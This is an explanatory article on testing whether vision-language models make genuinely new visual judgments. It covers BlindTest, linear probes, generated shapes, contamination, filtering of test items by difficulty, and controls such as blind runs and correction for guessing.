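# Testing Whether General-Purpose Vision-Language Models Can Make New Visual Judgments

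## What a general model is asked to do with an unfamiliar picture

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers set by training) of many Qwen models. Companies train these models for general use, on captioned photographs, scanned documents, charts and much else. Users then show them pictures nobody prepared them for and ask for a judgment, such as whether two stains have the same outline or whether one line runs into another.

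Testing for this involves showing the model a picture, asking a question and marking the answer. The result is hard to interpret because a wrong answer can have several different causes, and a right one can occur because the same item was in the training data. As an example, one invented item shows an odd closed outline, roughly like a puddle, in a panel on the left, and three more outlines in panels A, B and C on the right. The model is asked which of the three panels contains the same shape as the first. The answer is B, and a random guess would be correct a third of the time.

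### From pixels to an answer

The sheet starts as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. Software first resizes the grid to something the model accepts, and how much detail remains can depend on a setting the user never sees. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a low-resolution mode that turned the whole picture into 85 image tokens. These tokens are vectors (lists of numbers) that carry patches of the picture to the language model. The high-resolution mode added 170 tokens for every tile of 512 by 512 pixels, so a picture filling four tiles came to 765. By default, the system picked the mode.

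*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes the usual next steps. The model cuts the picture into non-overlapping patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 1,024 patches for a sheet 512 pixels square. It flattens each patch into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. The vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pictures into vectors for the language model, then updates each patch's vector with information from the other patches, so that a vector can carry information about the whole outline. A small connecting layer, the projection layer, converts the results into the format the language model uses. Some models also merge neighbouring patches at this stage.

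The language model receives these image tokens together with the text of the question. It produces its answer one token at a time, where a text token is a word or a piece of one. If $\mathbf{v}$ stands for the image tokens and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the text, the model assigns the text the probability

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \mathbf{v}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, \mathbf{v}).$$

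For the puddle item, this depends on whether the model gives "B" a higher probability than "A" or "C" when it has to name a panel.

Detail can disappear at any of these steps. Resizing is the crudest. A dent three pixels wide on a 2,000-pixel sheet is less than one pixel wide when the image is reduced to 500 pixels, and later steps cannot recover it. The encoder then compresses each patch into one vector, and its training on captioned photographs does little to preserve the exact curve of a puddle, since captions rarely describe it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected another weakness in the common design, where the encoder finishes before the question comes in and so cannot encode the relevant part of the picture in more detail.

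The language model can also lose information. It has to find the right tokens, compare them and turn the result into a letter. When the reference and the candidates arrive as separate pictures, it does all of the comparing. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, checked this for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, and found that altering the first picture did not change the encoder's output for the second.

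### Instructions, examples and training

In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains instructions but no solved examples. A few-shot test adds a few solved examples, here perhaps two other sheets of outlines, each with its correct letter. These sheets pass through the same encoder and give the language model more tokens to compute with, but they don't change the model's weights, so a new prompt starts from the same model. Training, by contrast, changes the weights, and every later user gets the changed model.

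Solved examples do change what the test measures, though. Two solved sheets can show the model whether a rotated copy counts as "the same shape", whereas a zero-shot prompt has to state this in words.

*Seeing the Invisible* (2026) is a zero-shot test on pictures few people could read. It tested 19 vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 1,200 questions about maps of radio fields in 17 cities, using the same images and prompts for every model. Guessing would score 27.4% overall, and between 20% and 50% depending on the task, so an accuracy figure from such a test means little without the guessing rate.

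"Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, so a model can answer a question zero-shot even if it saw thousands of similar questions in training. The companies behind the leading models do not publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders can seldom determine the limits of the training distribution (the range of pictures, questions and tasks that the data covered). Nor can they often measure a distribution shift, which is any difference, deliberate or accidental, between the training data and the items a model is given later. An evaluator can still decide which part of a test item to make new.

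### Four ways for an item to be new

| What is new | The odd-shape item under this change | What the model can still fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| The picture, of known things | The outlines are a key, a mug and a leaf, freshly drawn | Names: the reference is a key, and so is B |
| The object or pattern | The outlines are random closed curves with no name | The ordinary meaning of "same shape" |
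| The rule or question | The curves stay, but the prompt calls two shapes partners if one has exactly one dent more than the other, and asks for the partner | Its ability to tell dents apart and count them |
| The presentation | Same curves and original question, but each panel arrives as a separate picture, or in white on black | Everything except the layout |

When an item is new in all four respects at once, a failure is very hard to interpret. Changing one respect at a time is slower but more informative. Zhang's study gives a clear example, with items similar to the puddle sheet. One picture shows four outlines with one marked as the reference, a second shows the same four in new positions, and the model picks the match from four letters. Qwen3-VL-8B got 63% right with nameable shapes and 41% with random closed curves, which were also copied exactly and used in the same kind of task.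 Guessing gives 25%. So the lack of names lowered this model's accuracy by about 20 points. This finding is about unfamiliar objects, not unfamiliar rules, since "find the same shape" is a very familiar rule.

### BlindTest

BlindTest, from Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, is the best-known test of basic visual perception in these models. Its original results are for models from 2024 and are now out of date, but much of the later debate started from them.

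The test has seven tasks, all using flat, computer-drawn figures. Three are to count how often two bent lines cross (never, once or twice), judge whether two filled circles touch or overlap, and name the letter circled by a red oval within a word. The other four are to count overlapping circles or pentagons, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the single-coloured paths between two stations on a toy subway map. Each question has two wordings, and most tasks vary picture size and line thickness. The full test covered four models: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

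| Task (accuracy in %) | Guessing | Mean of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 33.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Two circles | 50.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Circled letter | 5.8 | 79.4 | 87.9 |
| Overlapping circles | 20.0 | 39.4 | 66.5 |
| Overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 31.0 | 77.7 |
| Nested squares | 25.0 | 75.0 | 92.1 |
| Rows and columns | 4.6 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Subway paths | 33.3 | 48.9 | 58.2 |

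The overall mean was 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing. The paper also gives 100% for people, but this is an expected score, not a human baseline measured by having people answer the same items.

Circles, squares and counting are familiar to these models, so of the four kinds of novelty, BlindTest mostly offers new pictures of known things. Crowding made it hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% when the researchers moved the overlapping circles apart. Adding two solved examples to the prompt did not raise accuracy, which is also evidence that the models had not misunderstood the questions.

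Some of the errors seem to come from training. All four models counted five overlapping circles fairly well, but most did much worse with six. When Gemini 1.5 Pro got a figure with more than five circles wrong, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases, which the researchers attribute to the Olympic logo. Similarly, GPT-4o counted the rows and columns correctly in only 26% of empty grids but in 53% of grids with a word in each cell, which look more like the tables found in documents.

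By 2026, the best models were scoring close to 100% on the test. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 96.9% for its Qwen3.5-27B, released in February 2026, compared with 85.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, both from 2025. The Hugging Face page for the next Qwen model, *Qwen3.6-27B*, lists its score as 97.0% and that of Google's Gemma 4 31B as 87.2%.

The rise may not mean that models have become better at making new judgments. BlindTest had been public for a year and a half by then, along with instructions for generating unlimited items, so a figure of overlapping rings may no longer be new to a 2026 model in any of the four senses. The skill may also be narrower than the score suggests. Qwen reports that the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores only 34.8% on BabyVision, another test of elementary visual skills, when it cannot run code.

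### What a linear probe can show

The BlindTest paper also asked whether a model that gives the wrong answer about two circles does so because its vision encoder missed the gap between them or because its language model failed to use the encoder's output. This question has stayed more relevant than the paper's scores.

A linear probe is the usual tool for testing whether a model's internal vectors contain a given piece of information. The researcher freezes the model, runs many labelled pictures through it, and saves the vectors at one chosen point, then trains a separate, very simple classifier on them. For a yes-or-no question, the classifier computes a weighted sum $w \cdot v + b$ of the numbers in the vector $v$ and answers "yes" if the sum is above zero. Training finds good values for $w$ and $b$. The researcher then tests the classifier on pictures that weren't used in training. High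 accuracy means that the information is present at that point in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5-vision with 4.2 billion. They drew 11,100 new two-circle pictures, trained the probe on 8,880 of them, and kept the rest for selection and testing. They did the same on a smaller scale for line crossings. The probes scored at least 99.47% on both tasks with vectors from before the projection layer, and at least 99.58% with vectors from after it. The two models themselves answered 73% and 84% of the circle questions correctly, and 33% and 38% of the line questions, where guessing gives 33%. They conclude that the language models had the information they needed but failed to turn it into correct answers.

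This is strong evidence that the encoders captured the visual information the task required. It is weaker evidence about the language models, because the probe had 8,880 solved examples of exactly this task and the models had none. A probe's results also depend on its training examples. One trained only on widely spaced circles did poorly on close ones, although training on close circles carried over perfectly to distant ones. The paper extends the result by analogy to the four models that produced the 58%, which nobody probed and whose encoders are not public.

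A failed probe establishes even less, because another readout may recover the information it missed. The BlindTest probes averaged all the patch vectors of a picture into one. This happened to do no harm here, but averaging can erase information about which patches belong together. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) makes this point by citing earlier work in which a quadratic probe, which also multiplies the numbers in the vectors with each other, recovered from separate patches whether two of them belong to the same object.

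### Between the encoder and the answer

Later work has mostly confirmed that many errors arise after the encoder. One sign is that a better language model helps with tasks that seem purely visual. *VisOnlyQA* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked 23 models zero-shot about lengths, angles and shapes in scientific figures. In the version of the study that includes 2025 models, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.0% on figures from existing datasets, where people scored 93.5%. Among models with the same vision encoder, those with larger language models did better. Having a model describe the picture in words first can also help. *Are VLMs Really Blind* (Singh, Gupta and Garg, 2025) had models of the GPT-4o mini generation write a caption around keywords from the question, then had a language model answer from the caption alone. This raised GPT-4o mini's average score from 44% to 58%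 on tasks largely taken from BlindTest, though the gains on counting were erratic.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) used pictures for which six models' answers barely change when the picture is altered, and trained probes on each model's encoder to tell altered pictures from originals. In every model, probe accuracy was 66 to 71 percentage points higher than the share of answers that changed. This difference somewhat overstates what the encoders detect, since guessing between two equally common classes already gives 50% accuracy, but a gap remains after subtracting those 50 points.

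Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, followed one judgment through a whole model. Their picture has a short slanted line in the lower left corner and a column of 11 dots at the right edge, and the question is which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top one. Five vision-language models gave it in 2 of 299 trials, and most named dots in the middle of the column or lower. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a probe on the encoder recovered the line's angle to within 2.2 degrees on average, and to within 2.4 after the step that merges patches, so very little information about the angle was lost there. The team then checked which digit the language model ranked highest at each layer. The correct "1" ranked first around layers 35 to 45 of 64, and the last layers replaced it with answers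 around "5". This result calls for a little caution because it rests on a single picture whose right answer happens to be "1", a digit a model might rank highly in its middle layers for other reasons. Scoring models against people is also awkward here, because only 6 of the 131 human participants chose the top dot.

A probe can read information that a model doesn't use, so Zhang tested whether the model used what the probe read. On the random curves, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, while a probe at the position where the model forms its answer reached 64%. The gap was still 21 points after correcting for the model's preference for certain letters. Zhang then deleted the signal the probe relied on, or made it two or four times as strong, while the model ran. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so the model's answers did not depend on that signal. Zhang also applied a second kind of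 probe directly to the marked shapes. It already scored 100% at the encoder's output because the matching shapes were exact copies, so it measured little more than the picture itself.

The result was different for photographs. When the task was to find the same part on two different objects of one kind, such as the same joint on two different animals, the probe at the answer position did no better than the model's own 44% accuracy. Probing the image tokens gave about 16 points more, so some of the information in them did not reach the answer. Zhang traced the problem to a few attention heads that let tokens of the second picture draw on tokens of the first. Training only those heads, 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on this task by 25 to 28 points. The higher score is not a zero-shot result, because the model had been trained on the task. But the vision encoder was unchanged,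 so the gain indicates that much of the original shortfall came from how the language model compared the two pictures.

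## Making pictures and questions the model has not seen

The simplest way to make an outline that no model has seen is to have a program draw it at random. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLMs Need Words* for shapes they call squiggles. Their program picks anchor points one after another and draws a smooth curve through them, and more points make a more complicated squiggle. The task has the same form as Zhang's, with the reference shape marked "REF" and the four candidates labelled A to D. For comparison, the team ran the same task with ten ordinary shapes such as squares, circles and stars.

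When answering directly, Qwen3-VL-8B matched 99.7% of the ordinary shapes and 57.1% of the squiggles. Google's Gemma 3 12B matched 72.7% and 40.2%. Zhang also found higher accuracy on ordinary shapes, but the scores for nominally the same Qwen model were much lower (63% and 41%). The two teams drew different shapes and asked the question differently. A percentage from a generated test therefore depends on the generator and its settings as well as the model, so the difference between two conditions of one test is safer to quote than either percentage alone.

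Ordinary shapes are also simpler than squiggles, so the missing names might not explain the lower accuracy on squiggles. To check, Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles, such as "brick", using single pictures without any comparisons between pictures. Its matching accuracy rose from 29% to 86%. The training also gave the model practice with those particular squiggles, but the model did use the names in its step-by-step answers, reasoning that REF is a brick and D is a brick, so the answer is D.

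A generated item is a new picture, and if the program draws its shapes with random curves, it also shows a new object. The rule being tested is usually familiar, unless the programmer invents a new one. Because the program places the shapes, it can record the right answer, and the evaluator can make the items harder as needed. *JigShape*, a 2026 set of jigsaw puzzles, varies difficulty by changing the number of pieces. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, fell from 70% to nearly the guessing rate on 8-by-8 grids. Models trained on the puzzles scored above 97% on 4-by-4 grids but below 5% on 12-by-12 grids.

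Programs are less good at making pictures of faces, so Shahgir and colleagues used an image-generating model for those. They wanted to compare celebrities with people who don't exist, but real photographs of the celebrities would have differed from artificial pictures of the invented people in more than fame. They had the same image generator make four new pictures of every person, famous or invented, so that any artefacts would appear in both groups. They also checked which celebrities each vision-language model could name. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 83.9% of the known faces and 65.7% of the unknown ones.

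The main weakness of a generator is that every item can be new to a model while the type of item is familiar. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 1,000 generated pairs of squiggle pictures. Its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 98.7% on unseen squiggles of the same complexity, and from 28.6% to 90.5% on mazes of grid size 5, which come from a different program. The model had evidently learned to compare outlines. An evaluator who sees only the final 98.7% cannot tell whether it came from general training or from brief training on squiggles. Contamination normally means that test material was in the training data, but a model trained on the output of a public generator can get the same benefit without having seen any of the test items.

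### Shapes cut out of photographs

Curves from one recipe also tend to look alike. The Large Shapes and Textures dataset (LAS&T) takes its shapes from photographs instead. Software randomly picks one colour channel of a photograph, such as red, and a threshold. It turns pixels above the threshold white and the rest black. The outline of a connected region of white pixels then becomes a shape. That outline might follow a shadow and half a stone, a combination that has no name. The dataset contains about 350,000 such shapes.

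Each question is an image with four panels. Panel A shows a shape, and the model must say which of panels B, C and D contains the same shape, so random guessing is right 33% of the time. Each test has 500 of these images. From one panel to another, the shape may be rotated, change colour, or have a different texture and a different textured background. The researchers call the shapes from their extraction method "natural". They repeated some of the tests with "semantic" shapes, which are silhouettes of objects from a public collection of labelled photographs.

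All the published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025 and so are history. Those for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, show how the difficulty builds up:

| Shapes and changes between panels | From the picture | From descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, white on black, not rotated | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Natural, white on black, rotated | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Natural, new colours, rotated | 0.90 | 0.84 |
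| Semantic, new colours, rotated | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Natural, new textures, not rotated | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Natural, new textures, rotated | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Semantic, new textures, rotated | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro matched all the strange shapes in the plainest presentation, so the shapes alone were no obstacle. Its score fell by 22 points with textures and by 42 with textures and rotation. The advantage of nameable shapes grew from 5 points with plain colours to 19 with textures. On 500 questions the sampling error is about four points either way, so the 19-point gap is not noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar gap (0.63 against 0.79), but Qwen2-VL 72B had a gap of only two points.

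People scored 1.00 in all of these conditions, and so did a network that the makers trained only for shape matching. These results show that the items have an answer and that the pictures contain enough information to find it. Comparing the network with the vision-language models would be unfair, because the network had learned from images made in the same way, whereas the vision-language models answered zero-shot.

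The right-hand column comes from a two-step test. One model described the shape in each panel without referring to the other panels. A second model received only the descriptions and picked a panel. In the hardest condition, this worked better than using the images directly (0.68 against 0.58), but in the other conditions it was usually a little worse. The makers conclude that these models extract little more from a shape than a verbal description would contain.

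That may be right, but the result also depends on the wrong answers. If the other two panels show shapes from a very varied collection, a description like "long and thin with a hook at one end" is often enough to tell the shapes apart without the exact outline. Squiggles are harder to distinguish in words because they are all generated the same way. When Shahgir and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason step by step before answering, its accuracy on squiggles fell from 57.1% to 37.7%.

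LAS&T also gives some evidence that the language model is not the only source of errors. It froze two public vision encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and trained a small network to identify the shape from the single vector each encoder produces for a whole picture. On rotated natural shapes with new textures, this network scored 0.80 with CLIP and 0.63 with DINOv2. Some of the outline therefore seems to have been missing from those vectors already, unlike the gap between the circles in BlindTest. But a single vector per picture can miss information that the separate patch vectors hold, so a language model may have more information available than this test used.

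The makers also built some objects by hand. They coated some with sand, spices, coal or grass, moulded others, and took 130 photographs of them indoors and outdoors. Making new objects is a strong way to ensure that a model has not seen them before, though 130 photographs is a small sample. On these photographs, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.79 and OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, scored 0.90, compared with 1.00 for people.

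The models did about as well on computer-rendered 3D scenes as on flat shapes, or better, which surprised the researchers because 3D matching is objectively harder. They suggest that training on photographs of real scenes explains the result. Another possible explanation is that most of the 3D shapes have names, since they come from a library of human-made 3D models in known categories, which the researchers list as a limitation.

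No published results show how the leading models of late 2026 perform on LAS&T. Shahgir's 2026 study covers small open models released in 2025, and much larger models may well do better. Testing a new model on the released images would not tell us much, because it may have trained on them. More than 700,000 of them are free online, and their makers recommend them for training as well as testing. The extraction method is now more useful than the released images, because anyone can apply it to new photographs.

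### New questions about old pictures

Writing a new question about an existing photograph takes little work and keeps the test close to what people show these models. *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) contains about 19,000 items built from web images and Google Street View. One task blanks out a small square of a photograph and asks the model which of four patches belongs there. Other items are grids of nine photographs with one missing, which follow a rule such as each row containing three different colours or the number of objects going up by one.

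The question and the layout are new here, but the photographs may well have been in the training data, along with captions. This probably matters little for the missing patch, because no caption describes which piece of ceiling fits where. It matters more when a model can recognise the picture instead of making the judgment. For example, a model that knows two paintings are by the same person doesn't have to compare their brushwork. When Shahgir and colleagues asked models which of four paintings had the same style as a fifth, the models did better on painters they could recognise.

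Evaluators can also make a new test by sorting an existing dataset differently. SPair-71k is a public collection of photo pairs with corresponding points marked on both objects. Shahgir and colleagues divided its points into those with a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. Qwen3-VL-8B, answering directly, found 53.8% of the named points and 40.3% of the others. The photographs are old and the model may have seen them, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because it would have seen both groups of points.

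The difficulty of the patch task depends on how the wrong answers are chosen. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues sampled 64 patches from the same photograph, computed a vector for each with the vision network DINOv2, and used the three closest to the true patch as wrong answers. Across this and related tasks with blurred, rotated or heavily covered pictures, people averaged 90.4%. Two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, averaged 31.1% and 33.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The human score shows that the tasks are fair, but choosing wrong answers by their similarity in DINOv2 makes the test especially hard for models with similar encoders. Patches picked at random would usually be less similar to the true patch, so the same photographs would make a different test.

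### Contamination and private test sets

How bad contamination is depends on what was in the training data. If the data contained the picture, question and answer together, the model only has to recall the letter of the correct choice. Having trained on the photograph without the question helps much less, and thousands of similar items from the same generator teach the skill without revealing any test answers. Keeping the test private protects only against training on the picture, question and answer together.

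Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 new text and picture questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, all meant to be easy for people. They published 112 and withheld 432. This makes the exact questions new, although their objects, rules and layouts are mostly ordinary by design.

Keeping test items secret has its own problems. To test a company's model, the evaluator normally has to send the items to the company's servers, and their privacy then depends on the company's logs. The published sample also shows people what kind of items to train on. Kelly and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.97 between the public part and the full set, which makes the sample useful to outsiders, including those who want to train on similar items. The team works at Google, which sells several of the models that the test ranks, although OpenAI's ranked highest.

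Outsiders also can't find mistakes in questions they never see, and mistakes are common even in careful work. Kelly and colleagues organised their questions into families of near-identical variants, and 251 families passed a check in which at least three of four people solved the first question. The team's audit then removed 115 of those families because of ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, automatic grading problems, or variants that changed the task. An evaluator who skips such an audit and keeps the test private will probably never hear about these faults.

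Splitting a test into public and private parts allows a check for contamination, because a model that does far better on the public items was probably trained on them. Here, the team chose the public questions that best separated the models instead of drawing them at random, so the public part may be easier or harder even without contamination. A stronger sign of contamination is therefore one model whose gap between the two parts is out of line with the other models' gaps. For a generated test, the equivalent check is to run the generator again with the same settings and compare scores on the fresh and published items. This detects memorised pictures, but not whether a model was trained on other pictures from the same generator.

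### Keeping only the items that some model failed

Kelly and colleagues also chose their questions by difficulty. They kept a first question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The variants had to pass a similar filter with seven models. Many evaluators do something like this, since writing questions that every model answers correctly feels like a waste of time, but the score then measures performance on questions selected partly because models missed them.

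Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 puddle sheets like the one with panels A, B and C. Model F solves 900 of them. The evaluator keeps the 100 that F got wrong and publishes them as the test. Model G also solves 900 of the 1,000, so the two are equally good at the task.

| Model | All 1,000 sheets | The 100 that F got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| F | 90% | 0% |
| G, if it shares none of F's errors | 90% | 100% |
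| G, if it shares half of them | 90% | 50% |
| G, if it shares all of them | 90% | 0% |

G can score anywhere from 0% to 100% on the published test. The score measures how far G shares a selected set of F's weaknesses, not how well either model matches puddles.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of selecting or writing questions to defeat a particular model, using language models of that time and text alone. Filtering questions with a stronger model lowered the tested models' scores more than filtering with a weaker one. On two datasets of questions written to defeat a particular model, that model scored disproportionately low. There is also some evidence of shared errors. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 15 failed the same variant of one spatial question, while the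 other three questions in its family caused little trouble.

Sixteen of those 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so most of the models were tested on questions chosen because other models had failed them. This removes the crudest unfairness, that of F in the table. The questions are still not a fair sample of easy tasks, since a new model may inherit its predecessor's weak points. The team accepts this and describes the test as a set of tasks selected to expose blind spots.

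The filter is also looser than it sounds, because models sometimes slip by accident. With five models and four tries each, a question has 20 chances to go wrong. If every model solves it 99 times out of 100 and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

So nearly one in five such questions would pass the filter although they expose no real weakness, and even the panel's own models would answer nearly all of them correctly on a second run. An evaluator who wants to find real weaknesses has to rerun the questions that pass.

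Selecting hard items is useful because an unselected test soon stops being informative. Suppose two models solve 97% and 98% of everything an evaluator can think of. On 500 random items they make about 15 and 10 errors, and a difference of five could easily be luck. If the evaluator first filters 10,000 candidates down to 500 that gave older models trouble, and most of the two models' errors are among them, the models may differ by dozens of items, and people have to check only 500 questions instead of 10,000. This works well for ranking models or finding out what to fix, but the result is misleading if someone reads it as the chance that a model will get an ordinary item right.

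The evaluator can have both by recording what the filter removed. If the filter keeps a share $s$ of the candidates, the accuracy on the whole pool is

$$a = s\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{dropped}}.$$

For model G with half its errors shared, this is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.944, which recovers the 90%. Testing each new model on about a hundred randomly chosen dropped items is enough to estimate the second term roughly. Readers cannot correct for the selection without the size of the original pool and some dropped items to test.

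The way test images are selected can also inflate a model's score. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues needed photographs with reliable colour labels for their grids, so they kept only those where GPT-5 agreed with the label from the web search. They then tested GPT-5, which named colours correctly 97.6% of the time and the direction an object faces only 49.6% of the time. Most of that gap is probably real, but some of it may come from the filter, which removed photographs whose colours GPT-5 misread. People labelled the directions by hand, so photographs whose directions GPT-5 misread stayed in the test.

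Human scores can show the same effect. Individual people were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate questions that Kelly and colleagues gave them, and 90.8% of the time on the 136 questions that were kept. Part of the rise comes from removing bad or overly hard questions. The rest is automatic, because the team dropped every question that fewer than three of its four solvers got right and then computed the new score from the same answers.

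## Checking that the answer comes from the picture

A model that picks B on the puddle sheet may have compared the outlines, but it may also have guessed, favoured the middle letter or used a hint in the question. Five controls help to separate these explanations, and most of them require little more than running the same items again.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Explanation it can rule out |
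|---|---|---|
| Chance level | Works out what guessing would score | Luck |
| Blind control | Asks the same questions without the pictures | The wording, the answer options or general knowledge are enough |
| Cropped or swapped picture | Removes the part that matters, or changes it so that the right answer changes | Any picture of this kind would produce the same answer |
| Picture that contradicts what is usual | Shows, say, a dog with five legs | The model recognises the subject and recalls the usual answer |
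| Human baseline | Has people answer the same items | The items are unclear or the answer key is wrong |

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model works out a share $k$ of the items and guesses evenly among $m$ choices on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)/m$, and solving for $k$ gives the usual correction:

$$k = \frac{a - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58% on the rotated, textured shapes of LAS&T, where each question has three choices. Correcting for chance gives (0.58 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.37. The same 58% would give 0.44 with four choices and 0.16 on yes-or-no questions.

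The result is reliable only if the assumption behind the formula holds. A model that always rules out one panel and guesses between the other two scores 50%. The formula turns this into 0.25, even though the model has not fully solved any item. Small samples also make scores noisy. On 100 three-way items, pure guessing scores between about 24% and 43% in 19 runs out of 20.

The formula also assumes that each choice is right equally often. If B is the answer on half the sheets, a model that always picks B scores 50% without comparing anything, so the evaluator should also report the score from always picking the most frequent answer.

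### Asking without the picture

In a blind control, the evaluator sends the question and options but no picture. The evaluator should ask for a best guess, because a model that only points out the missing picture gets no credit, even if it could have guessed the answer.

Models can score very high on well-known tests without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and colleagues ran four 2025 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six established tests of general and medical image understanding, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Without any images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Guessing explains some of this, since it alone would keep 31% of the score on a four-choice test where a model normally scores 80%. The rest still makes a high score on these tests weak evidence that a model used the images. Models may still use the images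 when they have them, even if they could answer without them.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to write questions that can't be answered without the picture. They took 540 pictures from 21 public tests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each one, giving it different material to work from each time. They then tested eleven models, using another language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. The table shows results for two of the eleven, in percent.

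| Question | What Gemini worked from | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B, blind | Reference answers corrected by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (from the public test) | 74.3 | 69.3 | 8.7 | – |
| Question-Guided | Picture and original question | 46.1 | 45.7 | 5.4 | 21.9 |
| Subquestion-Guided | Picture and smaller questions about it, written in one go | 53.3 | 56.8 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
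| Multi-Signal | Picture, original question, smaller questions from a step-by-step chat, and a summary of the chat | 58.5 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Vision-Grounded | Picture only | 35.9 | 42.0 | 3.9 | 42.8 |

All eleven models did worst on the Vision-Grounded questions, scoring from 10.0% (Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal) to 42.0% (Qwen3.5-9B). The paper stresses that open models fell furthest, but Qwen3.5-9B is itself a small open model. The blind control covered the six smaller open models. Without the pictures, they scored between 1% and 9% on every type of question, so they did need the pictures.

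Singla and colleagues' blind control counts against their view that the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the new Vision-Grounded ones is a sign that models rely on the text. Qwen3.5-9B could answer only 8.7% of the original questions blind, so it had little help from the text to lose. On the new questions, its accuracy fell by 27 points, while its blind score fell by 5. Most of the drop must come from the new questions being harder. Some may come from flaws in the questions, since reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied.

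The team did not run the blind control on the five larger models because of cost, so the results show whether answers come from the picture only for small models. Small models are also the least likely to already know an answer. Without the picture, Qwen3.5-9B kept about an eighth of its accuracy on the original questions, far less than the 70 to 80% that models kept in the Asadi study. The models in that study are larger and may know more. Its tests are also mostly multiple-choice, which makes answering without the picture much easier.

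The team also tried two ways to raise the scores. First, they added solved questions about the same picture to the prompt, and the best-matched kind raised average accuracy by 8 to 18.5 points. Solved questions describe part of the picture in words, though, so this gain isn't evidence that the models saw the picture better. Second, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 440 of the pictures with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and properly formatted answers. Its accuracy on 200 questions from other sources rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the variant it had trained on. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the improvement came from the language model, which either used the image tokens better or gave better-formed answers.

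A prompt that contains background text as well as a picture needs more than one blind run. *SDGBiasBench* (2026), a test with satellite and street-level pictures, compares four versions of each prompt: the question alone, the question with the text, the question with the picture, and all three together. If the model scores as well with the question and text as it does with all three, the picture adds nothing to the score.

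Researchers still have to find the cause of a high blind score. *VisualOverload* (2025), a test on crowded scenes, collected the questions that most models could guess. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the wording, options and answers, and asked whether the models had succeeded through luck or a shortcut in the language. This is an easy way to find suspicious items, but a person has to check the model's judgment.

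### Black, cropped and swapped pictures

A model may behave differently when it gets no picture, so some evaluators send a useless picture instead. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) did this in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*. They tested Llama 3.2 11B Vision, an open model from 2024, so the results describe an older model. In visual entailment, the model gets a photograph and a sentence. It answers "entailment" if the photograph shows that the sentence is true, "contradiction" if the photograph conflicts with the sentence, and "neutral" if the photograph doesn't settle the matter.

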